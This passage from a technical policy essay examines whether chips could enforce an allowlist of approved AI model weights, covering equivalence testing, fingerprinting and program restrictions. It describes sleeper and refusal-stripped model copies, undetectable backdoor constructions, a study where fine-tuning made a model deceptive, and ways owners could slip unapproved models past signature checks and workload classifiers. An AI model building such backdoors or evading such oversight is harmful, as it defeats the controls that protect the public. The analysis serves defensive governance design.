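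Checking a random sample of the file doesn't save much work if very few blocks have been altered. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 were altered, a verifier would need to check up to 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one was altered, the verifier would need to check 95% of the file for the same chance, and might as well repeat the whole conversion.

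Alternatively, the authority could sign a separate file for every format it approves. This is simpler for the chip, and it works even when nobody can reproduce the conversion, provided the authority makes the file itself or tests it thoroughly. Nvidia already has a separate signature for each model version in its catalog, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a new signature whenever somebody fine-tunes or quantizes a model.

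If an authority approved 500 models in 23 formats each, it would have 11,500 files to sign. Signing them would be quick, but testing them could take years. Users would also have to wait whenever a new chip needed a new format, and anyone who wanted an unusual format might never get it.

Reproducible conversion wouldn't remove the need for testing. Liu and Tsai describe an attack from 2025, *Mind the Gap*, in which the developer prepares the original weights so that the model behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization. Nobody tampers with the conversion, so everyone who repeats it gets the same harmful file. An authority that tested only the original would approve such a model. The attack failed when Liu and Tsai tried it on a model with half a billion weights.

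Separate signatures look manageable for a short list of large models, especially if developers publish official quantized versions, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-120b. To cover thousands of smaller models in dozens of formats, an authority would probably need reproducible conversions and a quick test of whether each converted copy still behaves like the original.

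## Deciding when a changed model still counts as the approved one

To accept converted copies without evaluating each one from scratch, an authority needs a rule for when two models count as the same. Suppose it has approved a chat model, and people submit four altered copies:

- The quantized copy has the same weights rounded to 4 bits.
- The translation copy has had further training on medical texts in Portuguese and English.
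- The unlocked copy has had further training that stopped it refusing dangerous requests.
- The sleeper copy behaves like the approved model until a prompt contains a secret phrase, and then it helps with anything.

Most people would want the chip to run the quantized copy and refuse the unlocked and sleeper copies. It is less clear whether the chip should run the translation copy, which is useful and probably harmless, but which nobody has evaluated.

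### Five possible standards

After each prompt, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Let f(x) be the approved model's probabilities after a prompt x, and g(x) the altered copy's. The authority could require any of the following:

- Identical outputs: f(x) = g(x) for every prompt.
- ε-equivalence: for every prompt, f(x) and g(x) differ by no more than a tolerance ε.
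- Top-1 equivalence: for every prompt, both models give the highest probability to the same token.
- Statistical similarity: the models disagree on at most a stated share of the prompts in some test distribution.
- Shared ancestry: somebody made the copy by altering the approved model's weights.

A copy can pass the ε test and fail the top-1 test, or the reverse. Suppose the approved model gives "yes" 51% and "no" 49%, and a copy gives them 49% and 51%. Each probability has moved by only 2 points, but the top answer has changed. Now suppose the approved model gives 99% and 1%, and the copy gives 60% and 40%. The top answer is still "yes", but software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will produce "no" forty times as often.

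Agreement on single tokens also overstates agreement on whole answers. If two models pick the same token 99.9% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce the same 1,000-token answer only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

If somebody could apply each standard perfectly, the four copies would fare like this:

| Standard | Quantized | Translation | Unlocked | Sleeper |
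|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| ε-equivalence | Accept only if ε is generous | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Top-1 equivalence | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Statistical similarity | Accept | Depends on the test prompts | Depends on the test prompts | Accept |
| Shared ancestry | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Top-1 equivalence would rule out the quantized copy because rounding is bound to swap two nearly tied tokens on some possible prompts. Taken literally, requiring identical outputs would even rule out the approved file when it runs on different software. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) points out that optimized programs introduce small numerical differences that build up through the computation.

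So the standards that cover every prompt would exclude the dangerous copies, but they would also exclude nearly everything else. A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to check whether a large model meets them.

### The difficulty of checking every prompt

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, and inputs from a bounded region, such as all inputs between 0 and 1. In this setting, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning et al., 2021) proved that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) proved the same for top-1 equivalence.

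Suppose a puzzle has 50 on/off switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 3 is on, switch 8 is off or switch 20 is on", and you have to find a setting that meets all the conditions. There are about 10¹⁵ settings, and no known method solves every such puzzle without the time growing exponentially with the number of switches. But you can check a proposed solution in moments. Problems whose solutions are easy to check belong to a class called NP, and this kind of puzzle is among the hardest in the class, which makes it NP-complete.

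Anyone with a fast way to compare networks could solve the puzzle too:

1. Build a ReLU network with one input per switch. It outputs 1 if the inputs solve the puzzle, and if the puzzle has no solution it outputs 0 everywhere. (A few extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)
2. Build a second network that always outputs 0.
3. Ask whether the two networks are ε-equivalent, with ε set to one half.

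The two networks are equivalent exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast checker that worked for every pair of networks would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The 2021 proof follows the same plan but starts from a different problem, deciding whether a single network can ever produce an output that meets given conditions. It pairs that network with a copy that has an encoding of the conditions added.

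For top-1 equivalence, the 2024 proof first needed an extra step to show that its starting problem is just as hard with strict inequalities. The inequalities had to be strict because a tie between two top answers doesn't count as a violation.

The "co" in coNP means that "no" answers have short proofs, whereas in NP "yes" answers do. A single prompt on which two models disagree proves that they aren't equivalent, but no known method gives a short proof for every pair that is equivalent. An authority could therefore justify a refusal by publishing one prompt, while the owner of an equivalent model might have no practical way to prove that it should be approved.

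Requiring identical outputs, with no tolerance, doesn't make the check easier. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) covers this case. An algorithm can decide the question in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but the problem is coNP-complete for networks with two or more, and large language models have dozens of layers.

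### What this means for real models

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every pair of networks, assuming the puzzles are hard, but a particular pair may be easy. For example, if someone has only reordered the hidden units and tells the authority the new order, the authority can restore the original order and compare the files.

Zhan and colleagues use this sort of structure in EMERGE, a tool that compares two programs running the same weights, one from the Hugging Face Transformers library and the other from vLLM, a faster serving program. One program may store a grid of weights with its rows and columns swapped, or combine several steps into one. EMERGE runs both programs, looks for places where the intermediate numbers match, and works from those matches up to the final output. It can compare two implementations of a 12-billion-weight Mistral model in about 350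 seconds. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones that the developers confirmed.

That would help an authority approve new serving software for a model, but it wouldn't settle whether the quantized copy is equivalent, because EMERGE doesn't compare different weights. EMERGE also doesn't provide a full proof, because some operations are too opaque to analyze and it tests those on random inputs instead.

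Excluding contrived networks probably wouldn't make the problem easy, according to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026). The paper considers networks with "generic" weights, which exclude special coincidences such as two weights cancelling exactly. It doesn't prove that the problem stays hard for these networks, but it takes as strong evidence the fact that any network has generic ones arbitrarily close to it.

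(Language models aren't pure ReLU networks, and their inputs are tokens instead of continuous numbers. In principle one could therefore try every prompt. With 200,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁵³ prompts of just ten tokens.)

Existing tools for proving equivalence work on networks far smaller than a language model. The 2021 paper describes an earlier tool that worked well on small cases, such as two networks with a combined 84 ReLU units. The 2024 tool, VeryDiff, handles aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 units each, and networks that classify handwritten digits. On the aircraft networks, it proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best general-purpose tool. On the digit networks, each proof covers only small changes to one image.

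Proofs over a large range of inputs usually fail simply because the networks are not top-1 equivalent. Teuber and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, always changes some answers. They propose requiring the same top answer only where the original network's confidence is high, such as 90% or more. Under this weaker requirement, VeryDiff could prove equivalence in 77 cases from particle physics, compared with 18 for the general-purpose tool. The exception would be risky for an allowlist, because an attacker could freely change the copy's behavior on any prompt where the approved model's confidence is low.

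Tools that check a single network can handle larger networks, but still not ones nearly as large as gpt-oss-120b. The largest test networks in the field's 2026 competition include VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, while gpt-oss-120b has almost 850 times as many. A typical question is whether tiny changes to one picture can alter its label. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Until this year, the competition's standard format could not express a property of two networks at once.

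I therefore don't expect anyone to prove that a quantized copy of a large language model is equivalent to the original over all prompts, and it probably isn't equivalent.

### Testing a sample of prompts

The practical alternative is to let the models' outputs differ occasionally. Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that a rule covering all inputs is too strict for compressed networks, because a single unusual input is enough to fail it. Such a rule also rejects a copy that goes wrong on 0.5% of inputs just as it rejects one that goes wrong on 10%. *SimCert* instead requires the outputs to be within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the inputs.

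SimCert calculates a guaranteed minimum for that share instead of estimating it from samples, but the guarantee can be very cautious. In one of the paper's illustrations, with a single input number, an older method guarantees that the outputs are close at least 14% of the time and SimCert guarantees at least 24%, but working directly from the same bounds gives at least 78%. SimCert's tests also used small networks, for aircraft and simple images.

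For a language model, the authority would have to draw prompts at random and compare answers. Let p be the true share of prompts on which the models disagree. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To say that the rate is below one in a million, the authority needs about 3 million prompts with no disagreements. If one disagreement turns up among them, the authority can only say that the rate is below about 1.6 in a million.

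The amount of computation is manageable. For the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example, running 3 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each on both the original and the copy would take 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, about one five-thousandth of the number used to train the model.

But a legitimate quantized copy will disagree with the original much more often than once in a million prompts, so the authority has to tolerate some disagreement, and a bad copy can then pass too. Suppose the authority allows disagreement on 1% of test prompts, and one test prompt in 1,000 is a dangerous request. The unlocked copy could answer every dangerous request, match the original on all other prompts, and pass with a disagreement rate of 0.1%.

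The authority can address this by testing dangerous requests separately. By the same formula, about 3,000 such requests without a harmful answer would show that the copy complies with fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests. This test would easily catch the unlocked copy. The translation copy would pass if it still refused such requests, but the authority would then be testing whether the copy is safe, not whether it is equivalent to the approved model.

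These figures hold only for the distribution of prompts the authority sampled. A rate of one in a million describes ordinary use, but the person who made the sleeper copy knows the secret phrase and can type it every time. If the phrase is ten random tokens, a tester guessing at random has about one chance in 10⁵³ of hitting it on each try.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, even a cleverer tester could not find the phrase without guessing.

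Their first result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a signature check that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. When the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Only someone with the secret key can make such an input. A tester who can query both the original and the altered model as often as they like would still have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ.

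The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power. An allowlist also depends on secure signatures, because without them anyone could forge approvals. But if signatures are secure, somebody can build a backdoored model that no realistic amount of querying will expose.

This result assumes a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs, whereas an authority would normally have the weights and might spot a signature check in them. The second result covers a tester who also has the weights and the training data, but only for two much simpler kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, which means passing the data through randomly chosen functions and training a simple model on the results. The other is a ReLU network with random hidden weights. These proofs also rest on stronger assumptions, that two mathematical problems,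 continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are hard to solve.

Nobody has proved the second result for a modern language model, but it is still a reason not to rely on inspection alone. In the Fourier construction, the attacker follows the training procedure faithfully on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. An authority that repeated the training with those numbers would get exactly the same model and might conclude that nothing was wrong. To avoid this, the authority would have to choose the random numbers itself.

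### Fingerprints and family trees

Because comparing behavior is so difficult, a verifier might instead check where a model came from. In research on this question, a fingerprint is a set of measurements that, unlike a hash, is supposed to stay much the same when someone alters a model but differ between models that different developers trained.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, introduced a fingerprint called TrFP. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and each layer updates the list. TrFP feeds the model 200 prompts and takes three measurements at every layer: how much the layer changes the state relative to its size, how that amount differs from the previous layer's, and how far the state has moved from where it started. With h for the state before layer l and h′ for the state after it, the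 first measurement is

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Swapping hidden units doesn't affect any of these lengths. TrFP counts two models as related if their measurements have an average similarity of at least 0.5, where the maximum is 1.

Tang and colleagues tested six methods on models from seven families, with a threshold of 0.5 for every method. They tested five of the methods on 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated pairs. The sixth, PCS, can't read one of the quantized formats, so they tested it on 84 related pairs and 588 unrelated pairs.

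| Method | What it compares | Related pairs it recognized | Unrelated pairs it told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal states | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal states | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Patterns of attention | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes between layers | 100% | 100% |

REEF classed every pair as related, partly because of a statistical flaw. Its formula gives two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976 when each set has 200 samples of 8,192 numbers. Correcting the formula helps, but models trained on similar text also develop similar internal states. A higher threshold would improve REEF's result but not fully solve the problem. Even with the corrected formula, one small Qwen model scored as slightly more similar to an unrelated Qwen model from another generation (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned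 version (0.674).

TrFP made no mistakes, but the test was fairly small. If the pairs were independent, no errors in 672 unrelated pairs would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.45%, and no misses in 98 related pairs with a miss rate of up to 3%. The true uncertainty is larger because all the pairs come from the same seven families.

Fine-tuning hardly affects TrFP. TrFP gave a similarity of 0.9995 between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 700 billion tokens. For the same pair, PCS gave 0.51 and ICS gave 0.02. TrFP's average similarity was 0.91 after pruning, 0.88 after quantization and 0.81 between a merged model and each of its three parents.

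Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to evade TrFP, simulating an attacker who knew how the method worked but not which 200 prompts it used. The attack pushed the similarity close to −1 on the attacker's own prompts, but the similarity stayed above 0.5 on the secret prompts, and stronger attacks damaged the models. An allowlist that relied on TrFP would have to keep its prompts secret, which is difficult if every chip needs a copy of them.

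Thakur and Khoury's method uses only the weights, so there are no prompts to protect. For each block of layers, it multiplies the input weights by the output weights, removes a pattern shared by independently trained networks, and compares what remains. In a test on small language models of about 30 million weights, related pairs scored at least 0.855 and unrelated pairs at most 0.004. Among public models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995, while seven independently trained models with the same architecture all scored below 0.001.

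Long further training lowers the score. CodeLlama, a programming model based on Llama 2, scored only 0.336, still far above the unrelated models. In a separate test on small networks, pruning 85% of the weights reduced the score to 0.58. A deliberate attack on such networks lowered the score to the level of unrelated models while reducing performance by 1.5%, and the researchers don't claim that the method would resist other attacks. The method works only if the two models have the same number of layers and the same width, and it doesn't show which model came first.

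Some fingerprints define a family more broadly. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from brain imaging to find groups of units that are active together, then compares how the groups' activity rises and falls as two models read the same text. It can match models of different sizes. For example, it groups Qwen's 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models together. This helps a developer who suspects that someone has enlarged a stolen model. But an authority that approved the smaller Qwen model because its abilities were limited would not want the approval to extend to the larger one.

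### Why a harmful copy keeps its fingerprint

Researchers designed these fingerprints to detect disguised copies of a model, so a good fingerprint must survive everything a thief might do, including fine-tuning. That makes it unsuitable as a test of safety. The unlocked copy is fine-tuned, so TrFP would probably give it a similarity of about 0.999. The quantized copy, whose answers have barely changed, would get about 0.88. Raising the threshold would therefore reject the harmless quantized copy before the unlocked one.

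A little fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a great deal, as the House committees' 2026 estimate of the cost of removing refusals suggests. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to many questions unrelated to code. Another experiment in the paper trained a model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the model's wider misbehavior also appeared only with the trigger. This second model is a sleeper copy, and it would also keep its fingerprint.

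Two models can also behave nearly the same without shared ancestry. In distillation, a developer trains a new model from scratch to imitate an existing model's answers. Thakur and Khoury correctly gave their distilled models a score of about 0.002, since those models share no weights with the original. A distilled copy of a dangerous model could be just as dangerous, but a search for descendants would miss it.

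Fingerprints are much better suited to enforcing a ban on models from particular developers, because such a ban depends on a model's origin. TrFP or a comparison of weights would very likely expose a startup that passed off a fine-tuned Qwen model as its own.

### Where to draw the boundary

Besides checking whether a model was derived from the approved one, the authority could limit how much its weights may differ, compare the two models' behavior on test prompts, or accept only copies produced by an approved procedure.

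| Rule | What it wrongly admits | What it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights within a set distance | Small changes that remove safeguards or add a trigger | Copies with reordered units, and some coarse quantized copies |
| Matching behavior on test prompts | Sleeper copies | Fine-tuned copies whose answers differ for good reasons |
| Approved procedure | Copies that turn harmful through bad training data or a trap in the original weights | Harmless copies made in any other way |

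Weight distance is the easiest criterion to measure but the least useful, because no limit on it would accept a model whose hidden units had been shuffled and still refuse one whose safeguards had been defeated by a few flipped bits. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of four public models, a direct comparison of weights lost more than 93% of its signal, although the models still did the same thing. Yet flipping as few as 25 bits can defeat a model's safeguards, which is far below the 0.2% of weights at which Liu and Tsai's test reliably caught random tampering.

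Behavior is closer to what the authority cares about. The authority could require only that a copy refuse whatever the approved model refuses. That rule would admit the translation copy, but it would also admit the sleeper copy, and more test prompts wouldn't change that.

With an approved conversion procedure, the authority doesn't need to prove that the converted model is equivalent to the original on all prompts. If the authority quantizes the approved weights itself, or repeats the conversion and gets the same file, the converter has had no opportunity to add a trigger. The authority would still have to test the result for traps that work only after quantization, and the test could miss one that also needs a secret phrase.

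I think the best available rule for the quantized copy is to require an approved conversion and then test the result on dangerous requests. This excludes copies made with unusual tools, but the owner can usually redo the conversion with an approved one.

The procedure is much less reassuring for fine-tuning, because the same software and settings can produce either the translation copy or the unlocked copy, depending on the training data. Even with harmless data, the authority would have to choose the random numbers to rule out a Fourier-type backdoor. The translation copy also needs its own approval, because its owner paid for training to make its answers differ from the original's.

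## Whether approving weights limits what a chip can compute

An authority could draw up a perfect list of approved models and still find that chips with the list run anything their owners like. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Accelerators run general programs, which their owners can write.
2. To such a program, a model's weights are ordinary data.
3. A chip can't distinguish weights from other numbers unless somebody also restricts the program.

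If all three are true, a chip that checks only weights will stop an owner who loads an unapproved model in the usual way, but not one who rewrites the loading program. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and GPUs load such grids for nearly every job, but *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* assumes that a chip can recognize the ones that belong to a model.

### Programs and numbers

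The chips that run most large models are general-purpose. NVIDIA's February 2021 blog post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* lists weather simulation, gene sequencing, robotics and cryptocurrency mining among the uses customers have found for its graphics chips.

Some accelerators support a narrower range of computations. Google's TPUs mainly handle arithmetic on grids of numbers and a few other mathematical functions, according to Petrie and Aarne. But an unapproved model needs the same operations as an approved one, so even a chip that could only run neural networks could still run an unapproved model.

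The premise about data is easiest to see in a small calculation. Suppose a program multiplies a grid of four numbers by a pair of numbers:

- top row (0, −1) times (3, 1): 0×3 − 1×1 = −1
- bottom row (1, 0) times (3, 1): 1×3 + 0×1 = 3

In a video game, this calculation turns the point (3, 1) a quarter of the way around the center of the screen. In a neural network, the same four numbers could be weights and the pair (3, 1) could be part of a prompt. The chip does the same arithmetic in both cases, and only the rest of the program determines whether the result is used to draw a picture or write a sentence.

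Weights typically take up a lot of memory and stay the same from one request to the next, and the program reads them repeatedly. The terrain map in a weather simulation has the same features. A programmer can also write numbers directly into a program instead of keeping them in a separate file, so the line between program and data isn't fixed.

### Recognizing a job by its pattern

A chip maker could try to recognize unapproved models by how they use the chip. Nvidia tried a similar approach with cryptocurrency mining. In the same blog post, it announced that the driver for a new gaming card would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, so that more cards would go to gamers. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that the limiter reacted only to Ethereum's algorithm and similar ones. Mining software could already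 get around the limiter by the time TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that it was gone.

Mining should have been easier to restrict than AI models, because every miner of a currency has to compute the same public function or the other miners will reject the result. Models have no such fixed form, and enforcing an allowlist requires identifying which model is running, not just detecting that one is.

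Petrie and Aarne consider automatic scanning of unmodified jobs. A monitor could measure power, clock cycles, memory use and the traffic between chips, and a classifier might use these measurements to identify a job as, say, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The classifier would flag some honest jobs and miss some forbidden ones. A company whose honest job was flagged might not want to reveal it to clear its name, though it could perhaps show a simpler harmless job that set off the same alarm. An evader with a copy of the classifier could keep altering a forbidden job until it passed. The alterations would probably slow the job down, but the evader might accept that.

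Keeping the classifier secret would help, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep it from a government, and some agreements would require both sides to see how the check works. They also suggest running improved classifiers on old records. That might deter a government that fears discovery years later, but a chip has to accept or refuse a model using the classifier available at the time.

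### Checking the declaration as well as the file

If the chip can't reliably find the weights, it could hash the memory locations that the owner declares, as in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

Suppose a company declares that block A holds an approved model. The chip hashes block A and finds a valid signature. The program then ignores block A and reads its weights from block B, which the company falsely declared as customer data. The signature check can't detect this, so the system also has to establish that the program uses block A as its model and runs no other model.

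To settle this, a verifier would need records of what happened inside the cluster, not just of what went in and out. Baker and colleagues point out that someone could encode forbidden weights in harmless-looking inputs or outputs, and that a cluster can also generate its own training data internally.

A fake training job might also get around the restriction by copying finished weights out of its supposed training data. To make this harder, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring training code to have a set structure, with separate functions to measure the model's error, calculate how to reduce it, and adjust the weights. The verifier would run each function in isolation. This would leave little room to hide anything in most of them, so reviewers could concentrate on the one that runs the model. Companies might have to write their code twice, once in this form and once for speed.

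Finding a disguised model remains an open problem even if the verifier trusts the system software and that software can read the chip's memory. Network taps also leave a problem open. A tap can record kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on an accelerator, but Baker and colleagues call showing that those kernels did only what the declared code describes "an unsolved problem". A verifier could predict the kernels from the declared code with a trusted compiler, or reconstruct the code from the kernels.

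Rice's theorem also limits what anyone can learn by reading a program in advance. If some programs do a certain thing and others don't, such as running an unlisted model, no general method can determine for every program whether it will ever do that thing. Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem but aren't sure how much it matters for AI jobs, which usually consist of simple operations on large grids of numbers.

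A developer could avoid the problem by declaring every operation beforehand, in a fixed list without branches. This would suit a model that performs the same steps for every token. Models such as gpt-oss-120b use different subsets of their weights for different tokens, so their list of operations would depend on the prompt and couldn't be fixed beforehand.

Alternatively, the chip could declare each operation as it happens, and a guarantee processor could repeat a random portion of them to check the results. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of records a second. A job running on 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, so the chips would have to share the analysis. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable method to develop, but say it needs significant research first.

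### How an approved model's behavior can change

Even if the declaration is true and the chip runs only the approved weights, the owner can still change what the model does.

The simplest way to give an approved model a new task is to change the prompt. Large language models can take up a new task from brief instructions and a few examples, without changing their weights. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers gave models a method for adding long numbers and some worked examples. The models then correctly added numbers that weren't among the examples.

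An adapter changes behavior with extra weights, which a chip that checks only the original file would treat as more data. (How an authority might approve adapters is a separate question.)

The program can also edit the model's activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. Suppose a layer receives the numbers h, multiplies them by its weights W, and adds some further weights b. If the program adds an extra list of numbers v to h beforehand, the layer computes

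W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv)

This edit has the same effect on the layer's output as replacing b with b + Wv in the weights file, but it leaves the file's hash and signature unchanged.

Finally, the surrounding software affects what a model can do. It picks each token from the model's probabilities, sets how many attempts the model gets, and may screen the answers. It also connects the model to tools. With access to a command line, a model that might otherwise only describe how to break into a server can try to do it, using the same weights.

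*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* addresses this by proposing that approval cover the whole AI system, including the scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions). That would cover everything in this list except what users type. No authority could approve every prompt in advance, so its evaluation of a model has to allow for prompts it hasn't seen.

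### A fixed model as a general computer

In theory, prompts alone can make a fixed transformer compute anything. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models.

Giannou and colleagues designed a transformer that works like a simple computer. Its input contains a list of commands, a memory, and a scratchpad for intermediate results. The transformer carries out one command, and its output becomes its next input. One version needs only one kind of command, which subtracts the number at address A from the number at address B, stores the result at B, and jumps to command C if the result is zero or less. If A holds 3 and B holds 5, the result is 2 and the transformer moves on to the next command. If it subtracts 3 again, the result is −1 and it jumps to C.

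Computer scientists have long known that this one command is enough to write any program. The transformer for it has nine layers, and longer programs don't require more. Other versions, with 13 layers, can invert a matrix or train a small neural network described in the input. The transformer's weights stay the same throughout, so a chip that checked their hash would not detect that the transformer was training another network.

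Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a similar result for prompts. There is a single transformer of fixed size such that, for every function f that a computer can calculate, some prompt makes the transformer calculate f:

answer(prompt for f, followed by x) = f(x)

The same prompt works for every input x. The proof goes as follows:

1. Write the function as a program for a very simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine has seven kinds of instruction, such as moving along a tape, writing a 0, or jumping to another instruction if it reads a 1.
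2. Spell out that program in the prompt.
3. Build a transformer that writes down each step of the program as it goes, so that it can always work out the machine's current state from what it has written.

The transformer can't have memorized the answers, since it has a fixed size and there are infinitely many functions. Without the written steps, a transformer can't even determine whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

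These results are about what is possible. Giannou and colleagues set the weights by hand, and warned that their design has nothing in common with how developers train real models. Qiu and colleagues also built their transformer for the purpose, and assumed that it does arithmetic without rounding errors. Neither result shows that an approved chatbot could follow a program for billions of steps without a mistake.

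The cost would be absurd even if it could. Suppose someone wanted an approved model with 100 billion weights to imitate a forbidden one of the same size. The forbidden model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the approved model had to write just one token for each of those operations, and spent 2 × 10¹¹ operations on each token it wrote, the total would be

2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²² operations

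A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 15 months to produce one token of the forbidden model's answer. The prompt would also have to contain the forbidden model's 100 billion weights, far more text than any current model accepts.

A transformer with matrix multiplication built in, like some that Giannou and colleagues designed, would be much faster, so an authority would have to make sure that nobody submitted such a network for approval as an ordinary model. Otherwise, the theory gives evaders little practical help. They would do far better to write an ordinary program that loads the forbidden weights and runs at full speed.

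### Restricting the program too

An authority that wants to close this gap has four main options, which differ in how much other work they disrupt.

| Response | Scientific computing | Graphics | Software development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each inference program together with its weights | No change | No change | New approval for each release of an inference program |
| Run only signed programs | New signature whenever a scientist changes the code | Signatures for every game's graphics code | New signature for every test version |
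| Use fixed-function inference hardware | Needs other chips | Needs other chips | New model designs may have to wait for new hardware |
| Audit samples of work | Scientists keep records and allow re-runs | Impractical on home computers | Developers record versions and settings |

An authority could rule out unapproved adapters and edits to activations in approved runs by approving an inference program along with the weights, and requiring that the program allow neither. This causes little disruption because it doesn't restrict other software, but for the same reason it doesn't stop the chip from running unapproved models. The owner can prove to a verifier that a chip ran the approved program and weights, then run something else on the same chip later.

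Approving weights would limit what a chip can compute only if the chip also refused every unsigned program. The draft security standard from Thiergart and colleagues already calls for accelerators to check a signature on all code, but it is meant to keep intruders out, so the chip's owner could presumably sign any code. Under an allowlist, the approving authority would have to control the signatures instead.

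Requiring approval for every new version of a program would be a heavy burden on programmers, who have to run a program to find out whether it works. If 200 engineers each tested 50 versions a day, the authority would receive 10,000 requests a day from one company. People couldn't review that many, and signing them all automatically would restrict nothing.

Games contain many small graphics programs called shaders, which calculate things like light and shadow. The driver usually compiles them on the player's computer for that particular card, so the authority can't sign the compiled versions in advance. It could sign the compiler instead and let the chip run whatever it produces, but a compiler that accepts any code would also compile a program that runs a forbidden model.

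The same thing happens with PyTorch, the library that many AI developers use. PyTorch runs whatever script a developer gives it, so signing PyTorch amounts to signing every script, which recreates the original problem with scripts in place of weights. A transformer that follows a program in its prompt is an extreme case of this problem, but PyTorch runs scripts without the 15-month wait.

Signed programs therefore restrict a chip only if the programs are narrow. Petrie and Aarne describe one way to arrange this, a framework that gives developers a limited set of commands and is their only way to use the hardware. It might have one command to load an approved model and another to generate text, but no command that accepts other weights. Honest users would never face a false alarm, because they would have no way to express a forbidden job. They would have to adapt their work to the framework,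 though, and anything its designers hadn't thought of would be impossible until the next version. Cutting PyTorch down to a framework like this would be quicker than starting afresh, but PyTorch's developers didn't write it to withstand attack.

Fixed-function hardware, such as the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose, has the same limits built into its circuits. It couldn't run weather forecasts or render video game graphics, so a data center that does several kinds of work would need several kinds of chip.

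### Auditing samples instead

An audit lets chips run any program and checks afterwards whether some of the work was what the owner claimed. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier re-run random samples and check whether the declared job produces the recorded result, and whether anyone could have produced that record without running the job.

For a language model, the verifier picks some prompts from the records, runs the approved model on them and compares the answers. An owner might declare a program that uses a safer model only for questions about safety. Finding every hidden trick in such a program would be very hard, but the verifier only has to notice when the program misbehaves on the prompts that people actually sent. A trick that affects many of those prompts will probably turn up in the sample.

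A fair comparison requires good records, because small differences in rounding can change an answer. *A system overview* lists what the owner would have to record: the type of chip, the exact quantized weights, how the work was divided among the chips, the software versions (including any custom kernels), and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so keeping these records adds only modest work.

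As with workload certificates, the verifier also has to compare the declared work with the chip-hours available. If the chips don't record how long each job took, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating it:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, can range from below 1% to about 90%. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips all day, or 24,000 chip-hours, and its software reaches 40% of peak speed. The verifier assumes that good software would reach 50%, so the declared work accounts for only 19,200 chip-hours. The remaining 4,800 equal 200 chips running all day, enough for about eleven copies of Kimi K3. The verifier can't tell from these figures whether the company is hiding work or just has inefficient software. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies improve their software,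 which would also cut their electricity bills.

### Work that isn't AI

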